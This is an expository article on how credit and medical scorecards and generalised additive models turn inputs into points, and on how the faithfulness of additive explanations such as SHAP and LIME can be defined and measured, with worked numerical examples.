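# Faithfulness of additive and scorecard-style explanations of model predictions

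## How scorecards and additive models turn inputs into points

A scorecard is a model that looks up points for the range each input falls in and adds them up to get a score. Banks use scorecards to decide on loans, hospitals to estimate the chance of a stroke or a seizure, and courts and parole boards to estimate the chance of a new arrest. Anyone who has the table of points can check a score by hand, and the points also explain the score. For example, an applicant might lose 26 points for heavy use of credit and gain 17 for never paying late. Explanations of this form are also used for models that contain no table of points, where a separate calculation after training produces one number per input. In both cases, the explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the model's behaviour correctly. Judging this takes some knowledge of where the points come from, which for most scorecards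 is logistic regression.

### Odds, log-odds and logistic regression

If 80 of every 100 borrowers in a group repay, the probability of repayment is 0.8 and the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), or 1.39 in this case. Even odds have log-odds of zero, and a group in which 20 of 100 repay has log-odds of −1.39. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so a model that added contributions directly to a probability could predict 110%. Log-odds have no such limits. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each additional 0.69 (ln 2) doubles the odds, whatever their starting value.

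Logistic regression fits a sum on this scale:

ln(p/(1−p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The x's are the inputs, the w's are their coefficients, and b is a constant. Fitting the model means choosing b and the w's to minimize the logistic loss, which is the average, over the training cases, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A log-odds value z converts to a probability through p = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

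When the equation uses raw inputs, each input has a linear effect. A rise in credit utilisation (the share of a borrower's credit limit in use) from 5% to 15% must therefore matter as much as a rise from 85% to 95%. Scorecards avoid this by dividing the input into ranges and giving each range its own number.

### Building a scorecard

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes the usual workflow for building a scorecard and applies it twice to public data on 150,000 borrowers, where default means falling at least 90 days behind on a payment. The first step is to divide the inputs into ranges. For one card, a decision-tree algorithm chose the cuts, each time taking the one that best separated defaulters from the rest. For the other, Poretschkin started with ranges of equal size and moved the boundaries by hand. The algorithm split monthly income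 into eight ranges and the manual method into five, and both cards had a further range for missing incomes. Both methods split the number of payments 30 to 59 days late into none, one, and two or more.

Both cards follow some common scorecard conventions. Every range must hold at least 5% of the borrowers and some cases of each outcome. Risk must also move in one direction as the input rises, apart from a few exempt ranges such as missing income. The builders therefore decide part of a card's shape before fitting it. For example, a higher known income can never receive fewer points than a lower one, even if risk in the sample rises somewhere in the middle of the income range.

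Next comes the weight of evidence, which measures how common a range is among good borrowers relative to defaulters:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good borrowers in the range / share of all defaulters in the range)

Poretschkin's training data contain 105,000 borrowers, of whom 7,018 defaulted. The top income range, 9,900 and above, contains 13,999 borrowers, of whom 613 defaulted. This range has 13.7% of all non-defaulters and 8.7% of all defaulters, so its weight of evidence is ln(13.7/8.7), or 0.45. The lowest range, up to 2,692, has a weight of −0.30. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) points out that the weight also equals the log-odds of not defaulting in the range minus the log-odds in the whole population. For the top income range, this is 3.084 minus 2.636, again 0.45. A range with a weight of zero therefore has average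 risk.

Sudjianto and Burakov also derive a standard error for the weight, √(1/G + 1/D), where G and D are the numbers of good borrowers and defaulters in the range. It is about 0.04 for the top incomes. A range with 500 good borrowers and 20 defaulters would have a standard error of 0.23, which is large enough to change a card's points noticeably. The minimum size for ranges guards against this.

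The third step replaces each input value with the weight of evidence of its range and runs a logistic regression on the weights, with one coefficient per input. If the model had only one input, the coefficient would be 1, since the population's log-odds plus the weight already give the log-odds of each range. With several inputs, the coefficients are usually smaller because the inputs overlap. A borrower who has been 90 days late has probably also been 30 days late, so adding both weights in full would count much of the same evidence twice.

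What remains is a change of units. Lenders pick a number of points that doubles the odds of repayment and an anchor, a score that stands for some agreed odds. If 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or 28.85 points, and

points for a range = 28.85 × coefficient × weight of evidence

Poretschkin uses the same 20 points, so one can calculate the coefficients from the finished cards. On the semi-automated card, having ever been 90 days late has a weight of −2.302 and lowers the score by 36 points. With a coefficient of 1, it would lower the score by 66 points, so the regression used a coefficient of about 0.54. The points on the card therefore measure what this input adds once the others are in the sum, which is much less than its relation to default on its own.

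The two cards rank borrowers almost equally well. Their AUCs are 0.852 and 0.850, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good borrower scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Yet a monthly income of 2,500 lowers the score by five points on one card and three on the other, and each card has an input that the other lacks. Sudjianto and Burakov also found that the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. They compared weights of evidence, a free coefficient for every range, and a constrained model built from small decision trees, and all reached an AUC between 0.82 and 0.84. Because cards with similar accuracy can assign quite different points, the points primarily describe a particular card and only indirectly describe credit risk.

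### A worked card

The following card has three inputs. Its log-odds of repayment start at 2.0, and the middle range of each input serves as the zero.

| Input | Range | Log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 2.0 | 560 |
| Credit utilisation | under 30% | +0.8 | +23 |
| | 30–70% | 0 | 0 |
| | over 70% | −0.9 | −26 |
| Late payments | never | +0.6 | +17 |
| | over 24 months ago | 0 | 0 |
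| | within 24 months | −1.1 | −32 |
| Age of credit file | over 10 years | +0.5 | +14 |
| | 2–10 years | 0 | 0 |
| | under 2 years | −0.7 | −20 |

Every 20 points doubles the odds, and a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1. The score is therefore 600 + 28.85 × (log-odds − ln 30). Since ln 30 is 3.40, log-odds of 2.0 correspond to 560 points, which is the constant on the card. Every other entry is its log-odds value times 28.85, rounded to the nearest whole point.

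An applicant who uses over 70% of the available credit, has never paid late and has a credit file under two years old scores 560 − 26 + 17 − 20 = 531. On the log-odds scale, the same sum is 2.0 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 1.0, which means odds of 2.72 to 1 and a repayment probability of 73%. The highest possible score is 614, with a repayment probability of 98%, and the lowest is 482, with a probability of 33%.

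The card is additive in log-odds, so the same number of points can change the probability of repayment by different amounts. Moving from the lowest range of utilisation to the highest lowers every applicant's score by 49 points. This reduces the probability of repayment from 98% to 90% for someone with a spotless record and an old credit file, but from 73% to 33% for someone with a recent late payment and a new file. A reader who treats points as fixed changes in probability will misjudge both applicants.

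### The card as a generalised additive model

A generalised additive model, or GAM, is a model whose score is a constant plus one function of each input taken alone:

ln(p/(1−p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Statisticians call each f a shape function. Plain logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. On the worked card, they are step functions. The shape function for utilisation is 0.8 below 30%, 0 from 30% to 70%, and −0.9 above 70%. Those for the other two inputs also have three steps each, and b is 2.0. Nothing else enters the score, so the card fits the definition of a GAM. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) state in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that sparse GAMs with stepped shape functions are the most common models in financial risk scoring.

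Because this card assigns points by range, a rise in utilisation from 69% to 71% lowers the score by 26 points, while a further rise to 99% doesn't change it. Narrower ranges would make the jumps smaller, but each entry would be based on fewer borrowers. The zero point for each input is also a convention. Adding ten points to all three utilisation entries and subtracting ten from the constant would leave every applicant's score the same, but the printed explanation would look more favourable to heavy users of credit.

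A GAM cannot represent interaction, where one input's effect on the score depends on the value of another. On the worked card, the difference between low and high utilisation is 49 points for every combination of payment history and file age. If heavy credit use were harmless for people with long files but dangerous for people with short ones, no choice of points could express that, though tests can detect such cases. The unequal falls in probability above come from converting log-odds into probabilities and are not evidence of interaction in the card's score.

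### Small-integer risk scores

Medicine also uses scorecards, with few enough points for a doctor to memorize. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. A printed table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. Each additional point multiplies the odds of stroke by about one and a half, so this card too is close to additive in log-odds. A panel of experts chose its inputs and points. For other cards, developers fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients to whole numbers.

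Rounding to whole points has little effect on a credit scorecard with 28.85 points per unit of log-odds, because it shifts each entry by at most 0.017 units. Where one point is worth a whole unit, rounding can shift an entry by up to half a unit, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.65. It also removes every input whose coefficient is below one half in absolute value.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, measured how much rounding harms scorecards on six datasets. One dataset records 41,188 people whom a bank called to sell an account, and 11.3% of them opened one. Rounding each coefficient to the nearest integer removed every input from the final model, which then predicted 11.9% for everyone. In cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, this method had a mean AUC of 0.574. The best card they found under the same limits,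 at most five inputs and whole-number coefficients from −5 to 5, reached 0.760.

A common way to keep small coefficients from being rounded to zero is to multiply all coefficients until the largest equals 5, then round. This distorts the predicted probabilities, because inflating the log-odds pushes every prediction towards 0 or 1. Checking only how well a card ranks people can miss this error. On data about released prisoners, cards made this way ranked people nearly as well as the best card (0.692 against 0.699), but their predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the best card.

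Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding by searching among whole-number cards from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

logistic loss + C₀ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

over integer coefficients within set limits. The constant C₀ is the most fit that the method will give up to drop an input. Users can add conditions of their own, for instance that a history of seizures must never lower the predicted risk of another. Problems of this type are hard because the number of possible cards explodes as inputs accumulate. RiskSLIM exploits the bowl shape of the logistic loss, which lies above each of its tangent planes. A collection of tangents gives a cheap floor under the true loss. The algorithm divides the space of coefficients into regions and discards any region whose floor is already higher than the best card found so far. When the floor meets the best card, this proves that no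 other card within the limits does better on the training data. RiskSLIM completed the proof within 20 minutes on two of the six datasets. On the other four it stopped with gaps between 3.5% and 27.8%, though the cards it had found by then performed well.

One scorecard built with the method is 2HELPS2B, which uses six items to estimate the risk of seizures in intensive care and came out of work with Massachusetts General Hospital. The log-odds of a seizure are the score minus three, so three points mean a risk of 50%, four mean 73% and five mean 88%.

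A scorecard is coarse if every point must equal one unit of log-odds. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) drop that requirement in *FasterRisk*. They also object to the regression that usually precedes the rounding. Analysts often limit the number of inputs by adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients (the lasso), which also shrinks the coefficients that remain. In their illustration, penalised coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which adds rounding error to the shrinkage.

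FasterRisk first searches for a good model with few inputs and ordinary decimal coefficients. It adds one input at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at every stage, then swaps single inputs in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's coefficients by a series of factors, up to the one that brings the largest coefficient to 5, and rounds them one after another, each time making the choice that keeps a bound on the added loss lowest. In the conversion table, the log-odds are the total points divided by the factor, m. The credit industry scales its scores the same way, with 28.85 in place of m. Because of this division, the multiplication doesn't distort the predicted risks, as it did in the older recipe. On one of the FasterRisk cards for breast lesions, a point is worth about a third of a unit of log-odds.

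In tests by Liu and colleagues, FasterRisk ranked cases better than RiskSLIM and took far less time. On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, RiskSLIM exceeded its 15-minute limit for every card with more than one item. FasterRisk limits how much rounding can worsen a card's fit, but it doesn't prove that the card is the best one.

In the breast-lesion card, a few yes-or-no items also make up a shape function. The card gives one point for age 45 or over and three more for age 60 or over, so the shape function of age is a step function with values 0, 1 and 4. Liu and colleagues note that a risk score with enough such thresholds becomes a flexible GAM.

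### Two meanings of "additive explanation"

The phrase "additive explanation" has two meanings. The first is reading off the terms of a model that is itself a sum. In the worked example, −26, +17 and −20 explain the score of 531 because they were used to compute it. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) call models whose structure supplies the explanation "interpretable by design".

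The other is an additive attribution: points that someone computes after training, for any model, additive or not. The computation compares the case in question with a reference, which may be a single typical input or a whole distribution of inputs, and divides the difference in score among the inputs:

score(case) − score(reference) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Completeness means that the points φ add up exactly to this difference. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near the case. SHAP builds on Shapley values, which measure an input's average effect over all orders of switching inputs from the reference to the case. Zhong and colleagues class both methods as approximations and consider them unsuitable for high-stakes decisions because they are often unfaithful, incomplete or misleading. These researchers develop interpretable models,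 so their view represents one side of an ongoing dispute.

Suppose a bank replaces the card with a large ensemble of decision trees, and the ensemble happens to give the same log-odds as the card for two people, 1.0 for the applicant and 2.0 for a reference customer in the middle range of every input. The points must add up to the difference, −1.0. The card's own terms, −0.9, +0.6 and −0.7, meet this requirement, but so do −0.5, 0 and −0.5, or any other three numbers with the same total. Completeness gives no reason to prefer one set over another, so the attribution method needs a further rule for selecting one. Both kinds of explanation can look identical on paper, as a column of inputs with signed numbers beside them. But on the card, −0.9 for high utilisation applies to every applicant in that range, whereas a −0.9 from an attribution applies to one applicant and one reference, and the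 next applicant with the same utilisation may get −0.2.

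## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Nobody can tell from a column of points alone whether it describes the model correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Since there is no agreed way to compare reasoning processes, it is more practical to define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation's claims about the model's behaviour are true.

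An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a legal decision would then rest on a false account of the model's reasoning. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. In another of their examples, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the better-looking explanations, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

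DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured plausibility and faithfulness on seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They scored the words of each text in several ways, including by attention (the weights with which a neural network combines information from different words) and by LIME. They measured plausibility by how well the scores agreed with the human markings, and faithfulness by how far the model's confidence in its answer fell when they removed the top-scoring words. Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but removing the words LIME scored highest lowered the model's confidence more on all seven, though only slightly on two. For film reviews, the average drop was 0.19 with LIME, 0.13 with attention and 0.06 with randomly chosen words.

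Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can reject any method by finding one such input. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how far a reader can trust an explanation, and for which models and inputs.

### Completeness and stability

A complete explanation is not necessarily faithful, though the two properties are easy to confuse because completeness involves an exact equation. For the bank's tree ensemble, many different sets of points had the required total, and they can't all be right about what each input did. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) class completeness as an axiom, a property that a method has or lacks regardless of the model or dataset. If a method guarantees the right total for every model, that total is no evidence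 that its points describe this particular model correctly.

Stability means that an explanation changes little when the input changes little. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure its opposite, the largest change in the points φ within a distance r of the case x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

An explanation that gives everyone the same points is perfectly stable but explains nothing, and a faithful explanation can be unstable. The worked card's points for utilisation drop abruptly at 70%, so an explanation that smoothed over the drop would be wrong about the card. But some instability comes from the explanation method. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it both more stable and more accurate about the model.

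### True of the model and true of the world

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead a reader about borrowers or patients. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a complex one. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a linear regression on the data, a neural network on the same data, and a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. The linearity score measures how closely the surrogate g matches the network f:

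λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The linearity score is an R², the share of variance in the network's output that a linear approximation accounts for. A score of 1 means the approximation matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. A first check used x·sin(x) plus noise as the target, a wave that no straight line follows. The network learned it with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected.

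The second dataset contains medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network well, with a linearity score of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the plain linear regression 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate would therefore mislead a reader who took it as an explanation of why the network predicts well. The network's R² was nine percentage points higher than that of linear regression, and any gain from curves or interactions has to lie in the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate left out.

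It is harder to say why the surrogate did worse than ordinary linear regression. If both were exact least-squares fits on the same data, the surrogate's squared error would exceed the regression's by exactly the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. Here that part would be 11 of the network's 13 percentage points of unexplained variance, and correcting it would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high for insurance costs. Some of the gap between the surrogate and the regression probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, or from differences between training and test cases.

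The third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested on that group and on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate described the network about equally well in the middle and top groups, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group, where its typical error was 0.72 and the network's was 0.52, and more accurately in the top group, where its error was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93.

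Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example in which the weights of even a perfect model can be misleading. The model predicts Y from two features, X₂, which is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly and gives X₂ a weight of 1. In a medical version, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. If normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. An explanation that assigned points to age would then describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but a doctor who concluded from it that age and the disease are associated would be wrong.

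The example also shows the difference between two ways of changing an input. Editing only the entry for X₂ changes the output by the same amount, but when X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes in the opposite direction and the output stays the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a similar choice for Shapley values. One version fills in missing inputs while ignoring the known ones, which keeps the points true to the model. Another fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, which makes the points true to the data. The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application. Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough for finding faults in data, making scientific discoveries or deciding what to change in the world, and that researchers should formally define what counts as a correct explanation for each purpose.

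### Three measures and their disagreements

Even when the model is the only concern, there are several ways to test an explanation. Write s(x) for the model's score on the case being explained, with higher scores meaning stronger support for the output in question. Yeh and colleagues start from the idea that points should predict how the score responds to changes:

infidelity = E[(φ₁I₁ + … + φ_d I_d − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

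Here, I is a random change to the inputs, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. Each φ is a number of points per unit of change, so the sum is the drop in score that the explanation predicts. The second part is the actual drop. Low infidelity is good. If the only change considered moves all inputs to the reference at once, zero infidelity is the same as completeness, but infidelity can also test the points against many other changes.

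DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for explanations that name a set of inputs R without giving them numbers:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when the named inputs are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that those inputs alone can maintain the score. Evaluators also apply both measures to explanations that assign points, treating the few inputs with the most points as the named inputs.

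Suppose a model f = A × B has inputs that are both 1 in the case to explain and 0 in the reference. The score is 1, and setting either input to 0 lowers it to 0. An explanation that names only A does as well as possible on comprehensiveness, because removing A loses the entire score, but as badly as possible on sufficiency, because keeping only A also gives a score of 0. If the model instead outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, the results are reversed, because the score stays at 1 whether A is removed or is the only input kept.

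Points have a similar problem. Giving A and B half a point each is complete, because the half points add up to 1. But they predict a drop of 0.5 when one input is removed, when the true drop is 1. If the evaluator removes one input at a time, their infidelity is 0.25. Giving each input a full point has zero infidelity in this test but isn't complete, because the points add up to 2. If the evaluator always removes both inputs together, the half points have zero infidelity and the full points have an infidelity of 1.

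These conflicts come from interactions between inputs. When the score is a sum with one term per input, and all tests use the same reference, removing a set of inputs lowers the score by the sum of their terms. The terms then have zero infidelity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also select the same best set of any given size, because removing a set takes away the same terms that keeping only that set retains.

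In the A × B example, the measures give opposite results for one explanation. Someone choosing between explanations faces a worse problem if the measures rank them in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct such a case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). It has four inputs, all switched on, and a total score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three sets of points, with the top two inputs of each as the named set.

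| Points | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different set of points does best on each measure. The first set perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its top two inputs alone retain only 1 of the 20 units. Its points also add up to 18 rather than 20, so it isn't complete. Switching an input on never lowers the model's score, so the model itself isn't strange.

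### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by splitting every measure into three parts. The first is a distribution ν of comparisons ω, each of which pairs the case with an altered input. The second is an assessment rule ℓ, which records how favourable the model's response is to the explanation e. An aggregation 𝒜 then turns all the assessments into one number. Together they make up what the paper calls the faithfulness functional:

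Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

| Measure | Altered inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x after random changes | minus the squared gap between predicted and actual drop | average |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the named inputs | drop in score | average (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | x with only the named inputs | minus the drop in score | average (one comparison) |

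The paper rewrites eight published measures in this form, and each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Changing one part of the form sometimes greatly affects which errors a measure can detect. For example, one measure is the correlation, across random subsets of inputs, between the sum of each subset's points and the drop in score when those inputs are replaced. Doubling all the points leaves the correlation unchanged, so this measure, unlike infidelity, can't detect that they are all twice as large as they should be.

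From these reconstructions, Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Their argument has four premises:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and one can judge accuracy only against a definite claim.
2. Neither a named set of inputs nor a list of points settles which claim it makes. Naming A may mean that the score depends on A, or that A is enough to produce it.
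3. The eight measures share a standard of accuracy, the model's scores on the case and on altered inputs. They differ in the claim they test, the range of inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold.
4. Each reconstruction reproduces its original exactly, so the measures define different quantities. They are not better and worse estimates of the same one.

No measure can establish whether an explanation is faithful until someone states the claim the explanation represents, but after that the question has a definite answer.

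A rival view holds that one criterion is correct and the others test something else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes close to this view. It defines points as faithful if they predict the effects of a family of interventions within some tolerance, provided that the model's training covered inputs altered in this way. This condition is useful because a model may behave erratically on inputs unlike those in its training. But the definition doesn't specify the interventions or the tolerance, and whether points for A × B count as faithful depends on whether the interventions remove one input or both. Anyone applying the definition must therefore still make the kind of choice that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

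A more radical version of the rival view, which is harder to answer, holds that an explanation must match the computation inside the model. On that view, all eight measures use the wrong evidence. The third premise doesn't refute this, because the framework allows only measures based on the model's scores. The framework also excludes tests that retrain the model without certain inputs. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that theories of faithfulness could differ in this way, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and measure they studied.

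The measures could also be seen as imperfect instruments for one quantity, with measurement error causing their disagreements, but this explains only some of the disagreements. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that nobody has the true explanation to check the measures against. It describes a substitute from Chan and colleagues (2022), who ranked measures by how well they separate the explanations of real methods from random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, yet they give opposite results on A × B, where every score is known and there is no noise. Better measurement can't remove a disagreement of this kind, but it can help in other cases, such as when an evaluator estimates infidelity from too few random changes. Shanklin and colleagues also allow that some choices, including the reference used for removed inputs, may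 be a matter of measurement in one setting and of meaning in another.

The claim tested for faithfulness could come from how the reader interprets the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examined text models in which one component selects some words and a second component predicts from those words alone. The selected words seem faithful by construction. However, the first component could choose the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the selected words, for instance by selecting early words for one answer and late words for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On news articles with four possible topics, it reproduced the models' decisions 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. This doesn't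 prove that the models used such a code, but their design didn't prevent it.

They conclude that a faithful explanation must be right about what caused the output and match what people take it to mean. Faithfulness then depends partly on the audience, so the same points could be faithful for a statistician and unfaithful for a loan applicant. Shanklin and colleagues look instead to the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and they try this out on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Their approach keeps a widespread misreading from automatically becoming the standard, but an explanation can pass the test even if most of its readers draw a false conclusion from it.

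### What a list of points can claim

There are four main claims to consider for scorecards and additive attributions. The first is that the model reached its score by adding these numbers. This is true of −26, +17 and −20 for the applicant who scored 531 on the worked card, but not of points that someone calculated afterwards for a model that never added them, however closely their total matches its score.

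A second claim is about how the model's output changes if one input changes and the others stay the same. On the card, moving utilisation from the top range to the middle range adds 26 points for every applicant. The card does not show whether paying off debt would also change a borrower's other entries.

Points can also be used to rank the reasons for a score, in which case only their order matters. For the same applicant, heavy utilisation at −26 ranks ahead of the short credit file at −20. But the ranking depends on the reference, even when the arithmetic is correct. The card's builders could move the zero point for utilisation by ten points without changing any score. Utilisation would then show −16, and the credit file would rank first.

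Finally, someone may use the points to select a few reasons and discard the numbers. A lender might tell this applicant that the problems were heavy utilisation and a short credit file. That could mean the low score depends on these two inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. On the card, both claims are true relative to the middle ranges. Moving the two inputs to their middle ranges would raise the score from 531 to 577. Keeping them as they are and moving late payments to the middle range would lower it to 514.

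Some of the four claims can be true of a list of points while others are false. For example, an explanation of A × B that gives half a point each to A and B correctly selects both inputs as reasons and correctly ranks them as equally important. But it misrepresents the arithmetic, since the model multiplies the inputs instead of adding them, and it understates the effect of removing one input, which lowers the output by the whole point.

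## What the points show when the model itself is additive

Giving A and B half a point each misrepresented a model that multiplies its inputs. A scorecard doesn't have this problem because it computes the score by adding its points. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses this difference to argue generally that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

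### The exactness argument

An explanation of a complicated model is usually a second, simpler model. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell when. Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race as an input to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict new arrests. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

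An additive model needs no separate explanatory model that could misrepresent it. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) claim in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* that the shape functions of a GAM describe each input's contribution precisely, and that someone who plots them can understand the whole prediction rule. The claim is easy to prove. Let f be the shape function for utilisation. If only utilisation changes, from u to u′, the score changes by f(u′) − f(u) for every applicant, because all the other terms cancel. These differences determine f up to an additive constant. Two GAMs that give the same score for every possible combination of inputs must therefore have the same shape functions, apart from constants moved from one term to another.

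This proves that the terms describe the score correctly. They explain a lender's decision to an applicant only if the score really is the sum of its terms, the printed points are those terms, the decision depends only on the score, and the applicant is asking about the score.

Rules added to a scorecard can make the final score differ from the sum of the points. If a lender caps the score at 500 for anyone with a past bankruptcy, a late payment may not lower a capped applicant's score, even if the table lists a deduction for it. Adding up points for individual features also fails for models with interaction terms, which need a different kind of table.

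Rounding can make the printed points differ from the model's terms, so the points are exact only for a lender who adds them to score applicants. On the worked card, an applicant in the middle range of every input scores 560, but 559.6 before rounding. With a cutoff of 560, a lender who adds the printed points approves this applicant, and one who uses the unrounded log-odds doesn't.

Merging entries loses more information. A lender who reports utilisation and late payments together as "use of credit" would show −9 for the applicant with 531 points, which hides a −26 and a +17. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, a 2026 paper that explains credit models by groups of inputs, similarly warns that a group of inputs about revolving credit can count against an applicant because of high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and that the group's total doesn't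 distinguish between these causes. On an additive card the merged entry is at least the correct total of its parts, whereas in models with interactions the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values.

Decisions often depend on more than the score. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to combine that with the score somehow. Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, note in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that credit decisions are usually more complex than comparing a prediction with a threshold, and that a person may make them using the model only as a guide. If a loan officer turns down someone whose score was high enough, the points still explain the score correctly, but they don't include the reason for the refusal.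 If the table of points is open, the officer can at least see what it leaves out.

Showing the points also helps people find wrong inputs. When an input is wrong, the points still explain the score correctly, but the score is based on false information. An applicant who sees −32 points for a late payment that never happened knows what to dispute. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin calculates that with an error rate of 1% per entry, more than half of all completed forms would contain a mistake.

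### Log-odds, probability and the decision

Applicants may care more about their probability of repayment, or about the decision itself, than about a score. The same number of points can change that probability by different amounts. On the worked card above, losing 26 points lowers it from 95.3% to 89.1% for one applicant and from 71.1% to 50% for another.

Because points that add in log-odds don't add in probability, an explanation in percentages needs a rule for dividing the total change among the inputs. The applicant with 531 points has a repayment probability of 73.1%, compared with 88.1% for a customer in the middle range of every input. If the three inputs change one at a time from the customer's values to the applicant's, the applicant's clean payment record raises the probability by 5.0 percentage points if it changes first and by 13.2 if it changes last. Shapley values average each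 input's effect over all six orders. The table gives the Shapley values for the score, the probability and the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal).

| Output explained | Utilisation | Late payments | Age of file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | −26 | +17 | −20 | −29 |
| Probability, in percentage points (rounded) | −13.5 | +9.1 | −10.5 | −15.0 |
| Decision, cutoff 535 | −5/6 | +1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
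| Decision, cutoff 545 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

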